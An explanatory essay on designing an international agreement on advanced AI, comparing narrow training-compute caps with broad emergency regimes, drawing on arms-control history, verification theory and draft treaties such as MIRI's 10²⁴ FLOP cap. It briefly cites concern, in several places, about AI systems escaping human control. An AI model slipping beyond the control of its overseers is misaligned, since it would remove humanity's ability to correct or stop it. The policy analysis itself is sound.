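# Designing an international agreement on advanced AI: a narrow compute treaty or a broad emergency regime

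## The two designs and what they have to do

An international agreement on advanced AI is a set of promises between states about which AI systems anyone may build, with a way for each state to check that the others comply. Governments have held AI summits and founded national safety institutes, but proposals to govern computing power internationally are still conceptual or in early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

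Most proposals start from one of two designs. A narrow compute treaty mainly requires countries to keep AI training below a stated amount of computing power, with the checks needed to show that they comply. A broad emergency regime is a body or an agreed procedure that gains wide powers over AI when development reaches a defined danger point. The two designs are ends of a range, and real drafts mix them.

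*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists several dangers: economic disruption from rapid automation, new capabilities that weaken deterrence and tempt states to strike first, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Scher and colleagues worry most about humans losing control of AI systems, which they think could plausibly lead to human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely and how near such scenarios are, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every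 task. A drafter has to expect negotiating states to disagree about the risks too.

### Compute and the conversion rule

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI model. During training, chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model is called inference. Compute for both training and inference is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as addition or multiplication.

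The size of a training run, measured in total FLOP, is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). They relate as distance does to speed, and a treaty may need a limit on each.

Developers train large models in data centres full of AI chips, which are processors that carry out very many of these steps at once. Quantities of AI chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent has the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 reaches 989 trillion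 operations a second. The two methods mostly agree, because a chip's peak speed tends to double when the numbers are half as long, but a treaty still has to specify one of them.

With 8-bit numbers, then, an H100 has a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. No training run keeps a chip fully busy. At half the peak, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, one H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That gives a simple rule:

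training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵)

Sixteen H100s together do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes 625,000 seconds, or a little over seven days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about two years.

| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
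| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 years | 3 years | 12 days |

These times are rough, because using the chips less efficiently lengthens them and using number formats with fewer bits can shorten them on chips that support those formats. For scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take sixteen H100s eight years. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

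The table also shows why a compute treaty needs to combine a cap on training runs with monitoring of chips. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is hard to enforce if anyone may own 1,000 chips without inspection, since those chips could exceed the cap in twelve days. If inspectors monitor every cluster of more than sixteen chips, a violator with one unmonitored cluster would need two years. Scher and colleagues chose the two thresholds to work together in this way. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the monitoring threshold.

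### Why chips are easier to count than data or algorithms

Building an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms, and people to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these four inputs by how easily outsiders can detect each one, whether its owner can keep others from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers it has. Compute rated high on all four criteria, and no other input rated high on any.

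Datasets and training methods are harder to control than chips, largely because they can be copied. Once someone has published a dataset or a training method, others can easily duplicate it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The United States tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip is a physical object, and the capacity one user is using is unavailable to anyone else. Data and algorithms are also harder to measure. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier work that found model architectures hard to quantify and no objective or standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data.

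Chips also come from very few places. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines these chips require, and three firms make most of the specialised memory. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of the 2025 total. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to its *AI chips*, 72% of compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

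Large collections of AI chips are conspicuous because they are expensive and use a lot of electricity. An H100 cost $34,000 at release, and a current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Cooling and other equipment roughly double a data centre's power needs, so a site with 100,000 chips needs something like 200 megawatts. Researchers can find such sites without government help. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. A satellite survey of this kind would not pick out a collection of sixteen chips, which needs only about 32 kilowatts.

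Although chips are easier to count, many remain uncounted. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in the country. By the conversion rule, one hundredth of the median amount could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under two days if it were in a single cluster. The number of missing chips therefore matters more for a treaty than their share of the total. Knowing where a data centre is also doesn't establish what its chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues note that most data centres host ordinary computing alongside AI, and that telling the two apart requires the operator's cooperation or some form of monitoring.

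These properties help with training far more than with use. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a consumer hard drive. A state relying on counting chips therefore has to act before a dangerous model exists.

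### Two differences behind the labels

"Narrow" and "broad" describe how many subjects an agreement covers, while "emergency" describes when its duties begin. Scope and timing can vary independently, although the usual labels pair a short list of subjects with duties that apply now and a long list with duties that wait for a crisis. Duties that wait need a trigger, which is an event, a measurement or an expert finding that brings duties or powers into force.

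Four proposals show the range of designs. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty in 2023 that would cap compute at 10²¹ FLOP, an amount sixteen H100s can perform in about 17 hours. Barnett wants governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI development in case they later judge the risks unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft covers several subjects from the outset. The philosopher William MacAskill has sketched a convention, published by the research organisation Forethought, for when AI begins to speed up technological development dramatically.

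| | Duties apply from the start | Duties apply after a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Few subjects | Miotti and Wasil: a cap on training compute | Barnett: a training limit that states keep in reserve |
| Many subjects | Scher and colleagues: limits on training, chip ownership, chip production and research | MacAskill: a one-month pause to draft treaties on AI, weapons, space resources and more |

The categories overlap. Barnett's limit comes with restrictions on some AI research, because better training methods would otherwise let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Those restrictions make a compute treaty somewhat broader. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with features of both designs. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits from the start, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt their work if the risks proved unacceptable.

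The proposers disagree most sharply about timing. MacAskill expects that later the signs of danger will be clearer, more political leaders will be ready to act, and better AI systems will be able to help them deliberate. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and because once such a model exists, states have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. The second reason follows from the gap between 100,000 chips and a few, and it is a strong argument against any trigger that depends on first seeing a dangerous model.

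An agreement that waits for an emergency also takes preparation. The proposed "Global Compute Pause Button" would need work in advance, although its name suggests a power for emergencies only. It consists of compute caps, offline licensing and chip registries, and a registry is of little use in an emergency if nobody has filled it in beforehand. A drafter therefore does better to ask what each clause covers and when it starts than to ask this of the agreement as a whole.

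### The jobs any agreement must do

Both designs have to deal with the same six tasks, though the hard part falls in different places.

1. Set a rule. In a compute treaty this is a number and a definition of what counts towards it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes strict limits, above which states prohibit an activity, from regulated ones, above which they require a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals it compares give figures, and their strict limits on training run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold spread. In an emergency regime the rule consists of the trigger and the list of powers that it releases.

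2. Check it. Verification is the collection of evidence that a state is keeping its promises, and the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. Inspectors of a compute treaty would look for chips and for forbidden training runs. Some of the tools that proposals count on, such as meters built into the chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges not yet good enough for the purpose. A trigger that refers to what AI systems can do needs softer evidence still. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's score considerably, as Scholefield and colleagues report.

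3. Decide disputes. One state will accuse another of hiding a cluster, and the other will deny it. Under an emergency regime the parties may also quarrel over whether the danger point has arrived. MacAskill leaves that decision to a panel of leading experts. Scher and colleagues give overall control to a council that initially consists of the United States and China, and since the council acts by consensus, either member can block a decision.

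4. Respond to breaches. The options run from diplomatic pressure and sanctions to action that disrupts a forbidden project. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes for the sake of caution that no signatory can switch off another's chips. In that case the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

5. Change the rule. Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute, wears a fixed limit away. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Take an ability that costs 10²⁴ FLOP today, two years' work for sixteen H100s. After one year the same chips would need eight months at the slow rate and twelve days at the fast one. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review their cap at least once a year, which may be too seldom if the higher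 estimates are right. Limits may also need to rise as safety research advances, and Finke calls a condition for raising them a relaxation condition.

6. End. Finke examined termination clauses in arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that names the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They deal mainly with a single state that wants to leave early. Silence on the subject does not leave states free to go. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without an exit clause generally cannot withdraw alone unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Emergency powers need an end point of their own. MacAskill's pause lasts one month, but the convention could extend it.

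## Deciding how much to cover: the record of narrow and broad arms control

Drafters have to decide how many activities a rule will cover before they can set it. Governments have faced the same choice over weapons for a century. Many people conclude from this record that narrow agreements succeed where broad ones fail, and the early nuclear negotiations seem to support that conclusion.

### From the Baruch Plan to the test bans

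The broadest proposal came first. In March 1946 the US State Department released the Acheson-Lilienthal report, by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel doubted that inspectors could police a simple ban on bombs, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, and inspectors would have to judge the intentions of whoever ran them. The panel wanted an international authority to own or control the world's uranium and to run every plant capable of making bomb material. A government that ran such a plant itself would then be in breach, whatever its stated purpose.

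The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations that June. It added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began, and it wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, which it never received. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

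It is hard to say how much the plan's breadth contributed to its failure. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was building one, so any order of steps would have favoured one of them, and a ban on bombs alone would have led to the same dispute. Breadth did make agreement harder, because the plan would have put foreign managers and inspectors inside Soviet industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957, owned no mines and ran no plants making bomb material. The historian Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states put in place the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

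A ban on nuclear tests would have required much less, since countries could keep their existing bombs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a complete ban in 1958 and suspended their tests while they negotiated, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The talks stalled over underground explosions. Distant seismometers could detect them but could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

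In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of their test-ban talks and finished a treaty in under two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where states could detect them from outside with their own instruments, and it has no inspectors. Fallout dropped sharply, which was much of what the public had demanded, but testing continued. Of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, about three quarters were underground, most of them after the treaty. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

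A complete ban took another 33 years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers every nuclear explosion and provides for on-site inspections and a worldwide network of monitoring stations. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so the treaty is still not in force. It may still have restrained testing, since only North Korea announced a nuclear explosion between 1998, when India and Pakistan tested, and 2025. That restraint may now be weakening. Chinese and American officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss American allegations that China has resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

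### What other treaties limited, and how states checked

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Nobody inspected the shipyards, and the navies relied on spies and newspapers. Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that they could do so because a battleship took years to build and usually stood in the open during construction. Together with a London treaty of 1930, the agreement held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. But the 1922 treaty limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, and the navies built more of them.

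Fifty years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements with a similar logic. SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers, because satellites could count silos. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both sides then fitted more of their missiles with several warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, later one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

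The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapon, including its development and stockpiling, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two conventions have worked in practice. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, which the convention had no formal means of detecting. The United States later rejected a proposed inspection scheme because it feared that inspections would expose proprietary information. The chemical convention's inspectors can visit any member at about twelve hours' notice, and the member cannot refuse. By 2023 they had overseen the destruction of all declared stocks. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspectors, and the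 other members suspended some of its rights.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The comparison supports this less firmly than it seems, because biology is also harder to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that some lethal agents are microscopic and have several peaceful uses. The lack of inspectors may have weakened the convention, but it may also be a result of that difficulty.

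| Agreement | Negotiated | Parties | What it counted or banned | How states checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1921–22 | Five naval powers | Tonnage and guns of large warships | Espionage and the press | Lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Baruch Plan | 1946–48 | Twelve states on a UN commission | All uranium and bomb-material plants | International ownership and inspectors | Never adopted |
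| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1958–63 | US, UK and USSR, then most states | Nuclear tests except underground | Each state's own instruments | In force; testing moved underground |
| SALT I | 1969–72 | US and USSR | Missile launchers | Satellites | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1969–72 | US and USSR | Missile-defence sites and interceptors | Satellites | US withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969–72 | Most states | Biological weapons | No inspectors | In force; secret Soviet programme |
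| INF Treaty | 1980–87 | US and USSR | Land-based missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Satellites and inspectors | US withdrew in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–92 | 193 states | Chemical weapons, declared stocks and plants | Inspectors | In force; members destroyed declared stocks |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1994–96 | Most states | All nuclear explosions | Monitoring stations; inspectors once in force | Not in force |
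| New START | 2009–10 | US and Russia | Warheads, missiles, bombers, launchers | Satellites, data exchange, inspectors | Expired in February 2026 |

### What happened to New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and own up to 800 launchers in all, according to the political science site Good Authority. Inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments still promised to keep to the limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other had.

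In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended. Donald Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea", but by January he was saying "if it expires, it expires", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 with no American answer to the offer (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended letting the treaty lapse, saying Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023 (National Institute for Public Policy, NIPP, 2026). He called for a new era of arms control that includes China. By December there were still no negotiations with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

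Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no limits on weapons and no timetable. China has less reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but they seem to have agreed on nothing beyond that.

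The United States thus gave up the chance to prolong a narrow arrangement in the hope of a wider one, which does not yet exist. It had a fair reason to want more parties, because a limit on two states loses value as a third state arms. An AI treaty between the United States and China would have the same weakness if a third country could gather enough chips for a forbidden training run.

### Why inspections can reassure one side and endanger the other

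States rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races leave both sides poorer and a state can prove its restraint by letting its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their own country win a war or an arms race.

They model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that watches it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can deter secret arming only if

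[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for restraint, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the net gain it can expect to make.

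Suppose that S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the rival must detect at least 39% of the efforts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance is 20%, it must detect 94%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how sharply the required detection rate can rise when secret efforts become more likely to succeed. Better training methods and larger stocks of smuggled chips both speed up a hidden AI project, so monitoring that is good enough in a treaty's first year may be too weak in its third.

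Closer inspection raises τ, but it also reveals more. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly to hide from France and everyone else that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.

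Negotiators can ease the problem, as they did with the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would reveal only whether a departing missile was of the banned type. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from settings that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Because they selected those settings, their study cannot establish how often other obstacles, such as domestic politics, mattered more.

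By this theory, compute treaties have mixed prospects. Outsiders can see large data centres being built, as they could battleships. But an inspector with free access to the inside might learn how a company trains its models, which government agencies use the site and where a saboteur could do most damage. The risk is smaller at civilian sites that hold few other secrets, which is an argument for agreeing on access before armed forces move more of their work into the same buildings. If governments first sought access under a broad emergency regime during a crisis, they would be seeking it when the information was most valuable to a rival.

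### When civilian and military uses look alike

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore ask how easily an outsider can tell those uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, states need closer monitoring. If the technology is everywhere, closer monitoring exposes more unrelated secrets. They examined 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, and obtained this pattern:

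| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the combination of many uses and poor visibility a "dead zone". Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which fall in this zone, failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. Inspections could have helped settle such questions, but the Reagan administration judged that they would reveal too much.

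Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian systems to differ only in their inner workings, which governments will refuse to reveal. This is a serious objection to any treaty that bans military AI but permits civilian AI. A compute cap does not depend on that distinction, because a training run above the limit is a breach whoever orders it and whatever its purpose. Similarly, any nationally run plant for bomb material would have been a breach under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

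Inspectors would still have to distinguish a large training run from other heavy computing, and the data centre would still contain unrelated secrets. A cap on very large runs therefore seems closer to limits on warships than to limits on cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe do not test that comparison because their data exclude components such as microprocessors.

The two theories also explain SALT I differently. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar limits succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe answer that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962 but could not tell civilian rockets from military ones. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in silos while space rockets still flew from well-known launch sites, so the two were easier to tell apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments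 could make an AI treaty verifiable by requiring large-scale training to take place at separate, registered sites, as well as by using better sensors.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting the use of a capability instead of its possession. They acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack from which the victim can recover, but it is a poor answer to the danger that Scher and colleagues worry about most, an AI system that humans can no longer control.

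### What good compliance can hide

States keep most of the agreements they sign, which led some scholars in the 1990s to conclude that treaties need little enforcement. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) disputes this conclusion with an analogy. A school board member finds that an orchestra with 75% fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes at concerts than its rival, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra switched to easier music.

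States also choose what to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore compare treaties by depth, meaning how much each one changes what states would otherwise have done. In their model of two countries that cut tariffs, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts deepen. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Those figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the argument depends only on temptation growing faster than benefit.

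A compute cap could have perfect compliance because it was set above anything developers intend to train. Among the strict limits already proposed, the lowest would prohibit repeating DeepSeek-R1's training run, while the highest is far above the compute that run used. Drafters can estimate how much a cap would constrain developers by asking which planned runs it would stop. If it would stop none, a good compliance record won't show whether developers would obey a stricter cap. The same caution applies to an emergency regime, because every member can easily obey it until it is used.

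### Do narrow treaties work better?

Narrow treaties appear successful partly because they required so little. The nuclear powers that signed the 1963 test ban could continue testing underground. The Washington treaty allowed more cruisers, and SALT I allowed more warheads. In each case the signatories complied and moved some of their competition to what the treaty did not cover.

These agreements still achieved something. The partial test ban reduced fallout, the naval treaties saved money for more than a decade, and the ABM Treaty restrained missile defences for thirty years. No one can know whether governments would have reached a complete test ban sooner if they had refused the partial one. Less fallout probably meant less public pressure, but governments also disagreed about inspections, and that dispute might have continued anyway.

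An agreement's breadth hasn't reliably predicted its success either. The chemical convention and the INF Treaty banned whole classes of weapon and led to the destruction of large stocks. The biological convention also bans a whole class, but a founding member violated it on a large scale. In the more successful agreements, the parties could check compliance from outside or accepted inspectors whose access was tolerable. There are few treaties to compare, so this pattern is a reasonable guide for drafters but not a firm rule.

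A more basic objection is that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and NIPP (2026) mocks the assumption that they will. Much of the record fits this view. States banned chemical weapons, which had only a narrow military use, and both superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons after the INF Treaty. AI is harder to give up because governments expect it to matter to both their economies and their armed forces. The best reply is that a state may give up a valuable technology if it fears what that technology could do. Finke argues that governments accepted unusually intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. A deep AI treaty, narrow or broad, would need governments to hold a similar belief about AI.

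The most useful lesson for drafters is to anticipate where developers will shift their effort once a limit binds. Under a cap on training compute, developers would have more reason to improve their training methods and to get better results from finished models by running them with more compute. Like the 1963 treaty, a cap that ignores this could be fully obeyed without stopping progress towards the systems it was meant to prevent. Drafters could widen the treaty to restrict some research, as Barnett and Scher and colleagues propose, or keep it narrow and lower the cap as methods improve. Wider restrictions would leave developers fewer ways around the treaty, but research is much harder to observe than a data centre, and inspecting it would expose more secrets.

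## Setting the compute limit

A rule on training compute needs a threshold and a policy for training runs above it. Drafters have disagreed more about the policy than the threshold. Two of the three draft treaties compared here start a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the third has no automatic ban.

### Three draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets two thresholds. States would start regulating developers at 10²¹ FLOP, for example by requiring outside audits, and ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues give 10²¹ FLOP as the draft's limit, but that threshold only triggers regulation. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

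Some of the draft's wording would have large and perhaps unintended effects. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would outlaw models that already exist. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, so on a literal reading most of a modern training run would not count. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the higher of two figures, the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used.

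Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a compute threshold. National AI safety institutes would set it, decide how to calculate it and revise it. Developers above the threshold would submit their models for evaluation at intervals during training, and accredited private firms would audit their security and management. Careful developers could continue, and the institutes could halt the others, but decisions to halt would be based on evaluations that Scholefield and colleagues consider immature and unable to certify that a model is safe.

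| | Miotti and Wasil | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight starts at | 10²¹ FLOP | A threshold set by safety institutes | 10²² FLOP |
| Ban starts at | 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed point; institutes can require a pause | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Limits on research | None | None | Yes |
| Who revises the numbers | A yearly conference, later an agency | Safety institutes | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

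### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Scher and colleagues also published in conference proceedings in July 2026, is the most detailed of the three. It lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either country's inspectors can refuse. They also check that the run uses only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause a run that produces worrying abilities. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

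People could keep using models that predate the agreement, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The draft doesn't say whether successive runs on the same model count together toward this limit. If they don't, ten runs just below the limit would total almost 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse them, since each would need approval, but a cumulative limit would be safer.

Nobody could keep a cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, have a fast connection or work on the same job. That definition is meant to stop developers from spreading a large run over many small sites. Without it, 24 separate clusters of sixteen chips, costing about $12 million in all, could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month if splitting the work did not reduce efficiency. States would have 120 days to move larger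 clusters into declared sites, where inspectors would monitor them.

A technical body would keep the registers, run the inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. It would sit under the council of the United States and China, which acts only by consensus. The body's director-general could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Deadlock is therefore dangerous, because if better training methods make a lower cap necessary and either government objects, the old cap returns. Drafters could instead have the cap fall by a set factor each year unless both governments agree to keep it.

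A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would occupy sixteen H100s for two years and cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. That cost would not deter any serious developer, so nearly all the restraint has to come from monitoring large sites, where 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in about three hours.

The cap is also far below what leading developers now use. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the cap and would take sixteen H100s about a thousand years. Companies rarely publish figures for their newest models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which would put the largest runs of 2026 near 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, OpenAI used less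 compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* predicted that compute would rise again with GPT-6.

A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would stop every leading developer from training its next general-purpose model. It would cover few subjects, but it would change behaviour far more than most arms control agreements have.

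### Where the number comes from

MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, when containing it may already be impossible. They can estimate training compute before a run begins, although it tracks ability only roughly. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, predict how accurately a larger model will predict text. They don't show which practical abilities will follow, and they assume that methods and data stay the same.

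Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and MIRI calls its own limit a gamble. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins, and that secret improvements after that date would not make 10²² FLOP enough. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, since inspectors are more likely to notice 100,000 chips than 1,000. MIRI gave more weight to caution and to the progress it expected in the one or two years before an agreement could take effect.

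Laws have set their thresholds higher. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 order used 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. These laws require developers to report or manage risks, so they can be aimed at the largest models. A ban has to start below the danger point, with enough margin to last until someone revises it. A drafter can make that margin explicit:

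cap = D ÷ rᵗ

Here D is the least compute needed to train a dangerous model with today's methods, r is the yearly improvement in training efficiency, and t is the number of years until the parties can next change the cap.

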